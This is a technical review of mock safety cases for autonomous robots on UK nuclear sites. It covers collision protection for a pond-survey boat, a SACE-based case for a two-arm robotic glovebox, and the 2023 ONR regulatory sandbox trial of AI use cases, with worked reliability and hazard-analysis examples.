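Anderson and Dennis examine one hazard in detail, a collision with the pond or its contents. In their scenario, the boat damages the pond's lining and contaminated water leaks from the top 5 centimetres. A containment wall around the pond would hold the leak, so the public would receive no dose, and a worker nearby would receive less than 2 mSv. They base this figure on experience of such ponds, and expect a real licensee to use its own.

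Because the estimated dose is below 20 mSv, Anderson does not apply the rule that protection must still work after any single failure. The low estimate also puts the safety function in category C and the equipment in Class 3, the least demanding in each scheme. The estimate depends on the boat floating. A submersible could hit the wall several metres down, and much more water could then drain out.

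The boat may not need collision protection. Anderson (2022), in *Safety Cases for the use of Autonomous Systems in Nuclear Environments*, a set of slides for a RAIN meeting, suggests calculating whether the boat could ever hit the pond hard enough to damage it. A hypothetical 30-kilogram boat moving at 0.5 metres per second has a kinetic energy of ½ × 30 × 0.5², or 3.75 joules, about the same as a 1-kilogram bag of sugar after falling 38 centimetres. Anderson also describes Vega, a remotely controlled robot that surveyed a ventilation channel at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland. Vega's safety case required measures such as a lanyard for pulling the robot out, but no protection against collisions. Anderson and Dennis therefore warn against adding protection just because a robot is autonomous. For the mock case, however, they assume that the hazard analysis has shown a need for it.

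### Method 1: whiskers and switches

The first of the two solutions is a guard with whiskers that surround the boat. When a whisker touches something, it presses a small switch that opens a relay and cuts the power to the propellers. The guard has no programmable parts, so engineers can test all its functions. It shares a power supply with the boat's controller, but if the supply fails, the propellers stop too.

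Because a boat without power still drifts, Anderson's argument for the guard includes an analysis showing that the worst possible impact, plus a margin, is too weak to cause harm. Anderson leaves this margin blank too. To fill it in, a designer would have to decide on the boat's top speed and the length of the whiskers.

The intelligent controller still normally steers the boat around obstacles, and the whiskers matter only when it fails. Anderson's argument for Method 1 includes only one claim about the controller, that it will trigger the guard at most twice a year. Anderson and Dennis want a limit like this because frequent stops would wear out the parts and tempt operators to ignore the guard or switch it off.

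Anderson also recommends a simple guard for off-the-shelf and research robots, because their developers can seldom show production excellence and trouble-free use elsewhere is generally not enough evidence for a nuclear site.

### From demands to collisions

Each time the controller fails to avoid an obstacle, it places a demand on the guard. The expected number of collisions is

collisions per year = demands per year × guard's probability of failure on demand

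Suppose, with invented numbers, that the boat approaches an obstacle 40 times a day on 100 days a year, and that the controller fails to turn away in one approach out of 500. That makes 4,000 approaches a year, 8 of which place a demand on the guard. If the guard fails once in 100 demands, there will be 0.08 collisions a year, or one every twelve and a half years. If cloudy water makes the controller fail ten times as often, collisions also become ten times as frequent, even though the guard is unchanged.

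| Example | Demands per year | Guard's probability of failure on demand | Collisions per year | Average time between collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, clear water | 8 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 12.5 years |
| Invented, cloudy water | 80 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 15 months |
| Mock case, Method 1 | 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 5,000 years |
| Mock case, Method 2 | 2 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | About 1,700 years |

Anderson's totals are 0.0004 accidents a year for Method 1 and 0.0012 for Method 2. These are twice the figures in the last two rows because they include two more demands a year from propeller splash.

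The limit of two demands a year is therefore a safety claim, though a modest one, about a controller that uses machine learning. If demands arrive at random, a team would need a year and a half of operation without a demand to show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below two a year. Simulation could provide some evidence sooner. RAIN's white paper cites a field test of another robot in which a crude simulation reproduced 32 of the 33 software bugs. Simulation would be less useful for estimating how often a classifier misses a wall in murky water, unless the simulated images were realistic.

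The guard's figure of one failure in 10,000 demands is harder to believe. Anderson specifies components of the highest integrity level and four channels, any one of which can cut the power, but still considers the figure difficult to attain. Four channels help only if one obstacle triggers more than one of them and sludge or corrosion does not disable all four at once. Anderson suggests adding a simple short-range sonar that also cuts the power.

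The figure also conflicts with the equipment's class. In ONR's scheme, the best figure for Class 3 equipment is one failure in 100 demands, and one in 10,000 belongs in Class 1. An assessor could ask the licensee either to support the claim with Class 1 evidence or to reduce it. Reducing it may be better. With one failure in 100 demands and two demands a year, the boat would collide once every 50 years on average. That is less frequent than ONR's draft level for a single accident, which is once in ten years even for doses of 2 to 20 mSv. The licensee would still have to show that the risk was ALARP, but 299 realistic tests without a failure would support a figure of one in 100 for the guard, compared with about 30,000 for one in 10,000.

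A higher dose could change this conclusion. Anderson and Dennis think the same strategies can work for doses from 2 to 20 mSv. But in Anderson's slides, the target for a 10 mSv dose is a residual risk below 1 in 10,000 per year, and neither method's total meets it.

### Method 2: rules, two sensors and a vote

With Method 2, the boat can steer out of trouble, for example by running one propeller forwards and the other in reverse. The safety function now includes the controller itself. It is a rule-based program that repeatedly reads its inputs, picks an action by fixed rules and carries it out. An invented set of rules might be:

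- If there is an obstacle ahead and open water to the left, turn left.
- If there is an obstacle ahead and no open water on either side, reverse.
- If the obstacle is still there after two seconds, cut the power.

The image classifier and a separate collision sensor both look for obstacles. The collision sensor could use ultrasound or a laser, and its software is conventional. The two feed a one-out-of-two vote, so the controller treats the way ahead as blocked if either of them reports an obstacle. The vote misses an obstacle only if both do:

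P(both miss) = P(sensor misses) × P(classifier misses, given that the sensor has missed)

Suppose the sensor misses one obstacle in 100 and the classifier misses one in 20 (both figures are invented). If their errors are independent, the vote misses one in 2,000. But the argument includes no safety claim for the classifier, so it can't use the one in 20. We have to allow for a classifier that misses every obstacle the sensor misses, in which case the vote misses one in 100, the same as the sensor alone. In arguing for this design, Anderson calls the classifier an "unclaimed support", meaning that it probably helps but the safety case doesn't rely on it.

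This reasoning works only if the classifier cannot make matters worse. If it misses an obstacle, it cannot cancel the sensor's warning, because either signal is enough on its own, whereas SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images can cancel braking. False alarms from the classifier are still a nuisance, and one might turn the boat towards a real wall, in which case safety again depends on the sensor.

The controller is a more serious dependency. It receives the classifier's output, and there is no second controller of a different design. In arguing for independence, Anderson lists precautions that include electrical isolation between the classifier and the controller, a timer, and runtime monitors that check whether each decision stays within safe limits. But the monitors rely on the same sensors. Anderson uses formal verification four times on the same page to justify the remaining dependence.

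Anderson assigns one failure in 10,000 each to the sensor and to the controller with its monitors, then rounds the sum up to three in 10,000 to be conservative. In the reliability argument, these are "process based" claims, meaning they rest on how carefully the developers worked rather than on a count of failures. The sensor's figure is per demand and the controller's is per year, so a real case would have to convert one of them before adding them.

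### Program model checking

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a system has a stated property. In model checking, a tool checks whether the property holds in every situation the system can reach. Engineers usually apply it to a simplified model of the design, so the real program may contain a mistake that the model lacks. A program model checker avoids this problem by running the actual code.

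An ordinary test of the boat's controller follows one sequence of events, such as an obstacle appearing on the left and then disappearing. Whenever more than one thing could happen next, the model checker saves the program's state, follows one possibility to the end, then returns and tries the next. It checks each sequence against a property such as "whenever the controller believes there is an obstacle ahead, it eventually turns, reverses or cuts the power". If a sequence violates the property, the model checker reports it so that the programmer can see what went wrong.

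The method suits rules better than neural networks because a rule-based program has a limited number of distinct situations, or states, though that number grows quickly. In the assumptions for Method 2, Anderson warns that checking more than 100,000 states could take over a day, and that a program reaches this size when it has more than 16 events and actions in total. These figures fit a doubling for each extra event or action, since 2¹⁷ is 131,072. (Anderson writes that the sum should be squared, which would give only 289.) Developers can reduce the number of states by structuring the tests, but the method is best for a few high-level decisions.

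The result covers the controller's decisions, not the accuracy of its information. If the sensor misses a wall, a verified controller will drive into it. People can also introduce errors before the check starts. In Anderson's verification argument, engineers translate the requirements by hand twice, into Gwendolen, a language for rule-based programs, and into properties for the checking tool. If they misunderstand a requirement the same way both times, the program will pass the check. Anderson describes the result as a mathematical proof from requirements to working code, but the proof doesn't cover the manual translations.

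Anderson and Dennis knew of no program model checker that could handle time limits. Such a tool could show that the boat would eventually turn, but not that it would turn before it hit the wall. They therefore suggest a timer that cuts the power if the controller takes too long, which gives Method 2 much the same last resort as Method 1. There is also a gap in the underlying software, because Gwendolen programs run on Java and the mock case assumes a real-time version of Java qualified to SIL 3. Anderson noted beside this item that researchers in York had done some work on it.

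### Progress since 2023

In 2023 Anderson and Dennis thought Method 2 would be feasible in the medium term if the tools matured. Dennis has since worked on a smaller version of it. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a four-wheeled inspection robot whose navigation software is unverified. A separate Gwendolen program has one rule, to stop the robot if an obstacle comes within 5 centimetres. A small intermediary program passes on the navigation software's commands unless the Gwendolen program has ordered a stop, in which case it sends a speed of zero. The researchers proved that a model of this intermediary behaves as intended.

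The researchers tested the robot in a simulated nuclear waste store and in a laboratory with cones and barrels, some of which they moved while it was driving. In the laboratory, the robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the limit. In simulation, the safety program intervened so often that the researchers changed the route planner's settings, but it still intervened several times afterwards. The boat is a different vehicle in different surroundings, but the result is a reason to ask for evidence before accepting a limit of two demands a year.

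The formal check is weak evidence that the robot will stop in time. It checks that if the program believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes that it has stopped. The program adopts the second belief as soon as it has sent the stop command, whether or not the wheels have stopped. "Eventually" also sets no time limit, and a robot travelling at 0.5 metres per second covers 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second. In addition, the checking code printed in the paper can generate the belief "stopped" at random but never generates "too close". If the full code is the same, the property holds trivially, because the rule is never triggered.

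Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The safety program shares a computer and a laser scanner with the navigation software, although the design allows for separate ones. The check does not cover sensor errors or delayed messages, and the operating system has no safety certification. Stopping is not always safe, since the robot may stop in a hazardous place. A simple hardware cut-off could enforce their one rule, but they chose a program because they want later versions to do things a switch cannot, such as returning to a door.

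Method 2 has therefore advanced from a diagram to a laboratory demonstration of one rule. Some practical steps are now easier because a tool turns requirements written in structured English into logical formulas. But the model checker still cannot handle time limits. Licensees or regulators would also have to accept the verification tools before anyone could rely on them at a nuclear site.

### Is autonomy a barrier in itself?

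Anderson and Dennis conclude that autonomy is not necessarily a barrier to using robots on UK nuclear sites, because existing ways of analysing hazards and justifying protection still apply. Method 1 supports this conclusion for their boat, but the boat is a favourable example because the dose is low, a whisker can detect contact, and cutting the power leaves the boat afloat. A robot arm that lost power might drop a heavy container. Anderson and Dennis acknowledge that a gap remains where the autonomy itself has to provide the protection.

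They also say that Method 1 does not deliver all the benefits of autonomy. The loss depends on where the boat is surveying. In open water it is very small, because the intelligent controller steers and the whiskers touch nothing. Near walls and fuel racks, which may be the most interesting places to survey, the whiskers could stop the boat where it might have passed safely. Somebody may then have to restart or retrieve it. If that happens often, workers will be back at the pondside, and keeping them away was one of the reasons for choosing an autonomous boat.

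Method 2 would reduce these interruptions, but ALARP makes it hard to use without the whiskers. Anderson notes that ONR might see them as a practicable addition to Method 2 even for a dose below 2 mSv. If they are cheap and effective, the licensee has to fit them. The verified controller would then mainly keep the number of demands low, and its developers would need to support a claim of about two failures a year instead of one in 10,000 years. The weaker claim is much more realistic for a tool that has so far checked one rule in a laboratory.

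## A partial case for a robotic glovebox

*Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics* (Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues, 2024) describes another mock safety case for the nuclear industry, this time for a glovebox with two robot arms. Unlike the pond boat, the robot was real, and only its intelligence was imaginary. A glovebox is a sealed container with built-in gloves that let a worker handle radioactive material without touching it. The work takes long training, and there are often too few trained people to do it. The resulting backlog makes fatigue and mistakes more likely.

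The case came from RAICo (Robotics and AI Collaboration), a joint programme of the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, Sellafield Ltd and the University of Manchester. RAICo already had the glovebox and its arms, which it used to test remote processing of low-activity samples. For the safety case, the team added a hypothetical AI system. It would use cameras on the glovebox and on an arm to find a sample, then choose the steps needed to cut, clean and package it.

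The safety engineers could therefore analyse a real list of parts and question the people who worked on the equipment. RAICo also had vision software that could recognise objects for an arm to pick up. But the goal-directed AI did not exist, so the case could not include evidence of how well it made decisions.

### Why the team chose SACE

The team compared several kinds of guidance, including UL 4600 and general objectives for autonomous systems from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network. They wanted guidance that covered the whole development of the autonomous parts, did not favour one industry, and fitted with existing safety work. They chose SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments), which the University of York published in 2022.

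Mulvana and colleagues call SACE the optimal choice and say it has a record in medicine, aerospace and road vehicles. Two of the paper's six authors, Richard Hawkins and Matt Osborne, also co-wrote SACE, so the verdict is not independent. A year later, King and Nair (2025), in *The challenges of assuring an eXtra Large Autonomous Underwater Vehicle*, applied SACE to a defence project and reported struggling to find real-world uses of it. The choice still makes sense for an early-stage project, because SACE gives engineers a sequence of analyses to do while they can still change the design, whereas UL 4600 lists what a finished argument must address.

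### The eight stages of SACE

The current edition of *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) has as its top claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The two supporting claims are that the system is safe within its operating context and that it remains safe if it leaves that context. The user has to define "sufficiently safe". On a UK nuclear site, the definition would have to include ALARP and the dose levels.

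SACE supplements ordinary safety engineering. Engineers still need conventional methods for a leaking seal or a broken motor, and they can use AMLAS, the York method behind the SMIRK case, for any machine-learning component. The table shows how each stage might apply to the glovebox. The examples for stages 4 to 8 are invented.

| Stage | What the team does | Glovebox example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Defines the tasks, surroundings and situations in which the system acts on its own | An arm carries a sample across the closed glovebox |
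| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Finds decisions that could cause harm | The arm continues towards its mounting frame |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Writes requirements for the whole system that would prevent the harm | The arm keeps a safe distance from the frame |
| 4. Safety requirements | Divides these requirements among the parts | The controller must stop the arm within 12 centimetres |
| 5. Design | Justifies the design against the requirements | A separate monitor checks the arm's position |
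| 6. Hazardous failures | Looks for new dangers that the design creates | One arm blocks a camera's view of the other |
| 7. Operation out of context | Shows that the system notices when it has left its context and stays safe | The lights fail, so the arm stops |
| 8. Verification | Gathers evidence from tests, simulation or proof | Trials with non-radioactive samples |

By early 2024 the team had completed the first two stages and written some requirements for the third. The first stage has three parts: a description of the surroundings, a list of what the system can do on its own, and a set of operating scenarios. Even this stage took several rounds, because small changes to one part forced the team to redo others they had finished. They logged each change and the reason for it, and later used the log to justify the result.

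The level of detail matters at this stage. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose designers list "walls" among its surroundings but not what the walls are made of. Some sensors cannot detect a translucent wall, so the description would miss a hazard. With too much detail, the number of combinations soon becomes too large to analyse.

### What is true and what the system believes

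Traditional hazard studies focus on failures. An autonomous system can also do harm when nothing has failed, by making a bad decision or by making a sensible one based on a false belief. Stage 2 of SACE uses a method from *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid, 2022) to find such cases.

The analyst first draws a diagram of a task and marks each point at which the system has to decide something. Choosing whether to stop for an object counts as a decision, but recognising the object does not. For each decision, the analyst lists the available options and the relevant facts about the surroundings. The analyst then combines each option with what is true and what the system believes, judges the outcome, and writes requirements to prevent the harmful outcomes.

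Osborne and colleagues applied this to small robots that deliver packages in a university building. One of their examples is a robot approaching a blind corner with an object in its path. It can carry on, slow down, take another route, or stop. If the robot has information about the corner but carries on at full speed, the fault is in its decision. A rule requiring it to slow to 0.25 metres per second at blind corners would help.

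The same rule is useless if the robot doesn't detect the corner. The authors therefore also required the building's control system to impose a lower speed near blind corners. But that system has data only on permanent corners. A bag left against a desk can create a temporary one, so they required the robot itself to detect when something is blocking its view.

False positives also matter. A robot that wrongly registers that it is approaching a blind corner may stop suddenly, which the authors mark as potentially unsafe. SMIRK's designers had the same concern about ghost braking.

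A single yes-or-no fact gives four combinations of truth and belief, so *n* such facts and *k* options give *k* × 4ⁿ rows. With four options, one fact gives 16 rows and five facts give 4,096. Analysts have to leave out irrelevant facts and impossible combinations, and justify each omission.

To see whether this method saved effort, Osborne and colleagues also did a full HAZOP study of the robots. In a HAZOP, a team applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "other than" to every step of a process to find ways it could go wrong. The full study produced 834 lines of analysis but no further safety requirements for the robots. The decision analysis had produced 32 requirements, 29 for the robots and three for the building, and allowed a smaller HAZOP that covered only the dangerous decisions.

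This is encouraging, but the same researchers did both studies, on one kind of robot. Both studies also relied on the same diagrams, so if the diagrams left out a kind of interaction, both would probably have missed it.

### The arm and its mounting frame

SACE's standard form for a hazardous scenario gives what the system is doing, the relevant state of its surroundings, and the decision it makes. In the glovebox team's first published example, an arm is carrying an object, its mounting frame is in the way, and the arm continues along its path. The impact could damage the frame and breach the glovebox's containment.

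Mulvana and colleagues print the scenario and the resulting requirement, but not the analysis between them. A simplified version might look like this:

| Frame is in the path | System believes it is | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Continue | Collision caused by a bad decision |
| Yes | Yes | Stop or go round | Safe |
| Yes | No | Continue | Collision caused by a false belief |
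| No | Yes | Continue | No collision, but the decision was unsound |
| No | Yes | Stop or go round | Slower; a sudden stop might make the arm drop the object |
| No | No | Continue | Safe |

Both collisions lead to the same hazardous scenario. SACE leaves the belief out of the written scenario because a false belief is only one possible cause. But the designer still needs the belief column, because better planning would prevent one collision and better sensing would prevent the other.

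The team's requirement is that the arm must keep a safe separation from the frame while travelling. An engineer cannot test this until somebody defines "safe". Suppose the arm moves at 0.25 metres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react, and then slows by 0.5 metres per second every second. It needs

0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25² / (2 × 0.5) = 0.05 + 0.0625 = 0.1125 metres

to stop, or about 11 centimetres. If the object sticks out 15 centimetres beyond the gripper, the gripper has to start braking at least 26 centimetres from the frame. Any error in the measured position adds to this distance. The true-or-false table does not cover such errors. The system may correctly believe that the frame is in the way and still be 3 centimetres wrong about where it is.

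Mulvana and colleagues note that the requirement could lead to further requirements for the vision system. Because the arm's mounting frame does not move, it may be simpler for engineers to program a fixed zone that the arm must never enter, or to fit mechanical stops. The zone would have to allow for the largest object the arm can carry. The safety argument would then no longer depend on a camera recognising the frame.

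### Grasping with the wrong tool

In the other example, an arm continues grasping a radioactive object with the wrong tool (end effector) attached. This could contaminate the tool, damage the object, or both, and so spread contamination inside the glovebox. This leads to the requirement that the arm make sure it has the correct tool when it grasps an object.

The wording allows the arm to check the tool while its fingers are closing, when it may already have caused the damage. A stricter version would require the check before the arm touches the object, and forbid the grasp if the check fails.

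"Correct" also requires the system to identify both the attached tool and the object. A coded connector on each tool could identify the tool without any AI. But if the vision system mistook a fragile sample for a solid metal one and the arm chose a tool suited to metal, the connector would only confirm that the chosen tool was attached, and the arm would crush the sample. Evidence for this requirement therefore has to include the object classifier's error rate, broken down by the mistakes that lead to a dangerous choice of tool.

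Both requirements prevent a hazardous event but do not limit its effects. Mulvana and colleagues prefer prevention, following the order of the nuclear levels of defence in depth. They place safety functions for normal operation in the first two levels.

### What the team had to adapt

The robotic glovebox could do too many things for the team to produce a full set of diagrams and scenarios in the time available. They limited the scope to four tasks: moving an arm to a destination, grasping an object, preparing to cut a sample, and classifying objects. They included the cutting task because it was plainly hazardous, and classification because a mistake there could affect the other tasks.

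The authors think narrowing the case did little harm, since moving and grasping recur in many other activities. That is true of the method, but less so of the hazards the case covers. They left out autonomous posting of items out of the glovebox because the technology was not ready, though they knew it was hazardous. Posting moves material across the containment boundary, where an error could affect people outside. A case for a working glovebox would have to cover this step even if a person did it.

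The sealed box made other parts of the analysis easier. Its operators control the pressure, humidity and lighting, so few changes in the surroundings could endanger anyone. The possible harms were limited to cuts, indirect exposure to radiation from glovebox operations, and direct exposure after a complete system failure. The decision analysis produced many outcomes, so the team rated their severity and concentrated on those that could harm people.

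#### Hardware that already existed

The SACE guidance suggests that engineers begin with what the system must do and choose hardware later. The glovebox team had hardware constraints from the start and expects most autonomous systems to have them too, particularly in the nuclear industry. Taking the hardware into account early would have ruled out some scenarios and saved work.

But Mulvana and colleagues also warn that nobody can apply SACE after the hardware is fixed, because the analysis has to be able to change the design. Early hardware choices may restrict the robot unnecessarily or prove unsuitable once the hazards are known. Their own project falls awkwardly between these two positions, because the arms existed before the safety case. A reasonable compromise is to record existing equipment as a constraint in stage 1, keep the remaining choices open, and accept that the analysis may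 show the equipment to be unsuitable. The last condition is hard to keep once an organisation has paid for two robot arms.

#### How the team judged completeness

It is never obvious that a hazard analysis is complete. The team used peer review to decide whether they had considered all the relevant conditions, and they admit that this was not a systematic check. They also complain that SACE requires them to validate the output of each stage but gives no specific guidance on how.

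For hazardous scenarios, Hawkins and colleagues suggest in the current edition an independent review by a qualified and experienced person, or further analysis such as simulation. They do not explain how a team should judge when it has done enough checking.

Interviewing experienced glovebox workers could strengthen the check of the robot's hazard list. They would know which samples roll, stick or crumble, though they could not be expected to know which ones a camera will misidentify. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2024) includes a similar step in SACRED, a seven-step method that adapts ideas from SACE for a proposed driverless light railway in Berlin. That step checks the list of hazards by interviewing train drivers or reading reports of past incidents.

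### The price of the extra case

Mulvana and colleagues had completed two of eight stages, but they estimated that the project was about 40 per cent complete because they had found that much of the effort comes in the first three stages. This estimate may be optimistic, because the team had not yet reached verification. SMIRK's team needed more than 200,000 images to test a single component in a simulator, whereas the glovebox project would need to test both a physical glovebox and a real AI system.

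They also expect an AI safety case to take at least as much effort as the conventional case, which it does not replace. In the short term, this would roughly double the time spent on safety assurance. They do not report hours worked, and their estimate comes from one unfinished project whose staff were still learning the method. They expect later projects to take less time as organisations gain experience.

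The amount of analysis each autonomous decision requires is a good reason to ask which decisions need to be autonomous. The team found that fixed automation could easily replace an autonomous decision in a significant number of cases. For example, the arm could follow a programmed path to the cutting position instead of planning a new one each time. Each replacement removes a decision point and its rows of analysis. The authors warn that AI can make a sound system less safe, and they want a strong justification for using it.

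Osborne and colleagues had said two years earlier that conventional safety methods are enough for autonomous systems in controlled surroundings, such as automated passenger railways. A glovebox is also a controlled place, and most of the variation is in the samples. This suggests using AI to recognise a sample and perhaps choose how to handle it, and using fixed automation for most of the movement. Hume (2024), in a set of UKAEA slides titled *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, similarly advises engineers not to combine the AI techniques that are hardest to assess with the uses that matter most for safety.

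Remote control is another alternative. AtkinsRéalis, an engineering company, led the safety case for ARGO, a remotely operated robot that has worked in two gloveboxes at a Sellafield demonstration facility. ARGO keeps workers' hands out of the glovebox without leaving decisions to a machine, but it still needs an operator, so it does less to relieve the shortage of trained people. An ALARP argument for the autonomous glovebox would have to compare it with ARGO as well as with manual work, and most of the reduction in exposure might come from the remote arm alone.

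### A small system under rules for whole sites

Mulvana and colleagues found that guidance on nuclear safety cases concentrates on sites and facilities, with little for smaller systems such as a glovebox. They also report some incompatibilities between their approach and the current licence conditions. They do not list the incompatibilities, but say that the question needs a separate study.

Part of the difficulty is that the two kinds of case start in different places. A licensee has to justify an operation on its site and usually begins with faults, radiation doses and the equipment that limits them. It might treat the glovebox as one of many places where containment could fail, and rely on the building's ventilation and radiation alarms if that happened. A SACE case begins with a machine's tasks and decisions. It could explain in detail how an arm chooses a tool but lack the information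 needed to calculate a worker's dose.

The glovebox team's severity ratings, for example, use descriptions such as "indirect radiation exposure". This is enough to separate dangerous outcomes from inconvenient ones, but a nuclear assessor needs a dose estimate in millisieverts and a frequency. Without these figures, the licensee cannot decide whether a fault needs design basis analysis or which class of equipment should prevent it.

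The glovebox case could still support the facility's case through an interface like the one Wagner and Carlan want between suppliers of vehicle parts. The developer might guarantee a maximum impact on the glovebox walls and assume that the room's ventilation works. The licensee would check that assumption and calculate the dose.

Mulvana and colleagues ask for guidance on safety cases for individual systems. They also ask that Nuclear Safety Committees, which advise licensees, include people who understand AI. They consider acceptance by regulators and other organisations as important as the safety case itself, and as hard to achieve. To test the regulators' response early, RAICo contributed the glovebox case to a series of ONR workshops.

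### What became of the case

Neither a finished version of the case nor the nuclear template for SACE appears to be public. The team had also hoped to compare its results with regulatory requirements, write explanatory notes for other safety engineers, and reach an agreement with ONR on whether autonomous systems were viable under nuclear regulation. In November 2024 Hume was still describing the glovebox work as developing a "first of a kind" safety case, and did not say it was complete. The 2026 edition of SACE revises the verification stage and makes a few other changes, but its change history lists no nuclear version.

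RAICo's *Deployments* describes RoBox, a glovebox with two commercial robot arms in its ceiling, much like the one in the paper. RAICo aimed to deliver a fully automated RoBox to a UKAEA research laboratory in 2025, where it would handle low-activity samples by running sequences rehearsed on a prototype. These sequences are close to the fixed automation that the safety team had found sufficient for many tasks.

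In later work from the University of York, *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning* (Imrie and Stefanakos, 2025) describes a RAICo-funded project on a glovebox arm whose controller learns by trial and error. The researchers trained the controller in a simulator and built a matching test rig with an industrial arm, two 3D cameras, 3D-printed "fuel pellets" and a makeshift glass wall that could confuse the cameras. They used conventional hazard studies to derive requirements for classifying and placing objects correctly, handling them safely and keeping the glovebox intact.

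The researchers then used AMLAS to study the learned controller and planned to apply the method more fully. They did not continue the SACE case. The University of York presents the project as support for a future safety case, so it provides part of what the earlier team lacked, an actual AI system to test. The learned controller also makes the mounting-frame problem harder, because an arm that has learned its own movements may take a path that no engineer planned. A fixed limit outside the controller would be more useful on such an arm than on one that follows a programmed route.

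## The 2023 trial of mock cases with UK nuclear regulators

In 2023 ONR and the Environment Agency, which regulates radioactive waste and discharges in England, held a trial to learn what a safety case for AI on a nuclear site would need. Adelard wrote mock cases for two uses of AI: a robotic glovebox and a system that helps people inspect structures for defects. Regulators, engineers and researchers then examined the cases. Mulvana and colleagues connect their own glovebox case, which used SACE, with the same programme.

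The regulators called the trial a sandbox, a setting in which a company can discuss an unfinished idea with its regulator without applying for permission. The results are in ONR and the Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*, which says they are not formal regulatory positions. According to ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published*, the government contributed £170,950 and an industry forum paid for Adelard's work. ONR (2026) has since reported on a later sandbox.

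### From a problem to eight topics

An expert panel decided in March 2022 that the regulators would learn more from specific uses of AI than from a general discussion. Its members proposed examples, scored them and chose two. The organisers first planned three workshops, each examining the claims, arguments and evidence in more detail than the last, but the panel saw that serious problems might emerge only at the end. So the organisers switched to one broad workshop, the "sprint", followed by "deep dives" into the hardest topics.

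Each use case began with a short problem statement, which the participants challenged. The original statement for the glovebox was about using AI to optimise the robot's movements, and they found it vague and too easy. In the new version, the robot processes highly radioactive material that technicians now handle manually. A person can control the arms remotely while the AI pushes back through the controls to prevent collisions, or the AI can do the whole task while a person supervises from a distance.

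The inspection system supports the claim that inspectors will find defects before a structure fails. Human inspectors, helped by modelling, have about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a defect. An AI advisor would recommend places to inspect, while an AI supervisor could also decide that a place needs no inspection, which might spare someone a radiation dose.

At the sprint, Adelard presented the mock cases and the participants listed the benefits, difficulties and evidence they could think of. For the glovebox, they asked whether a safe state existed and how much force the arms could exert. They also asked whether the robot could cause a nuclear chain reaction by changing the shape of the material or bringing in a substance that slows neutrons. They then chose four topics for each use:

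| Robotic glovebox | Inspection of structures |
|---|---|
| Whether to put a reliability number on the AI | Phased deployment |
| Design of the whole system | How people and AI interpret data from different sources |
| Handover between AI and people | Keeping the safety case valid as the system is retrained |
| Modifications and future behaviour | Skills of designers, operators and their organisation |

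For each topic, the deep-dive group looked for the key claims and evidence and asked whether anything would stop deployment altogether. A group of about 15 people worked well for these discussions.

### The mock case beside the 2021 template

Adelard reused the top of its defence template almost unchanged, including most of the node labels.

| Part of the argument | 2021 defence template | 2023 mock case |
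|---|---|---|
| Top claim (C1) | The system is acceptably safe | The system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound |
| Side claim (SR1) | The requirements capture all the behaviour needed for safety | Meeting the requirements implies that the system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound |
| At the start (CD1) | The system meets the requirements | The same |
| Later (CF1) | The system will continue to meet the requirements | The same |
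| Support for SR1 | The requirements are well-defined, complete and valid | The safety, security and environmental requirements are each sufficiently defined |

The important change is in the last row, where Adelard divided the support for SR1 by quality in 2021 and by subject in 2023. A team could define all three sets of requirements carefully and still find that they conflict. For example, security staff might want a locked cabinet around the robot's controls, while safety staff want anyone to be able to reach the stop button. A side claim should justify the division by showing that the three sets work together, but the published diagram has no side claim at that point. Adelard broke the claims down further for the workshops, but the regulators' report shows only this top level.

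The wider top claim also means more work comparing options. Environmental regulation's counterpart to ALARP is "best available techniques", and a dutyholder would have to compare AI with conventional equipment under both tests. The participants wanted the benefits of AI to be clear before work began.

None of the nodes in the table mentions AI. Adelard introduced it lower in the argument, by identifying the properties of the AI component that could affect the performance of the whole system, including its surroundings and operators. It then argued that the designers had controlled each effect. This kept the workshops focused on the new problems. A licensee would have to add ordinary problems, such as a torn glove or a failed fan.

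### Giving the AI authority in steps

The inspection group worked out how an AI system could gain authority gradually. Today a panel of experts reads the inspection results and makes a decision. The AI could first give the panel its own interpretation, which one panel member would be responsible for presenting. Later it could make individual decisions that people can review, and eventually it could monitor a structure continuously and decide without review. The group would start with structures with no safety significance and run the AI alongside a fixed model to see where the two disagree.

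How quickly to proceed depends on the AI's authority, the harm a failure could cause, the complexity of the task, and whether the system keeps learning. ONR thought it would be difficult to use machine learning as the main argument for the structures that matter most to safety.

An AI advisor that only recommends extra inspections can do little harm if the inspectors remain as thorough as before, but an AI supervisor that can excuse places from inspection can cause more defects to be missed. Suppose that a set of structures contains 1,000 defects. Inspectors with a 90 per cent detection rate would miss 100. If the supervisor wrongly excuses 5 per cent of the defective places, 50 defects go unexamined and the inspectors miss 95 of the other 950, making 145 in total. Inspection records would not show the operator the 50 unexamined defects, because nobody checked those places. One remedy is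 to keep inspecting a random sample of the places the AI has cleared.

### A container that can survive the arm

For an autonomous glovebox, the most important engineering change was to replace the glovebox with a container that can withstand any force the arm could exert during a fault. Designers could also limit the arm's force or arrange the equipment so that the arm cannot reach the walls. With any of these measures, the claim that the walls will hold no longer depends on the AI's decisions.

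Specifying force alone is not enough, because the arm may be holding a tool that concentrates the force. In an invented example, an arm pushes with 200 newtons through a flat gripper of 20 square centimetres and exerts a pressure of 0.1 megapascals. The same push through a cutter tip of 1 square millimetre exerts 200 megapascals, 2,000 times as much. The designer therefore has to consider every tool and object the arm can pick up. A strong container also does not prevent a chain reaction or the loss of a sample.

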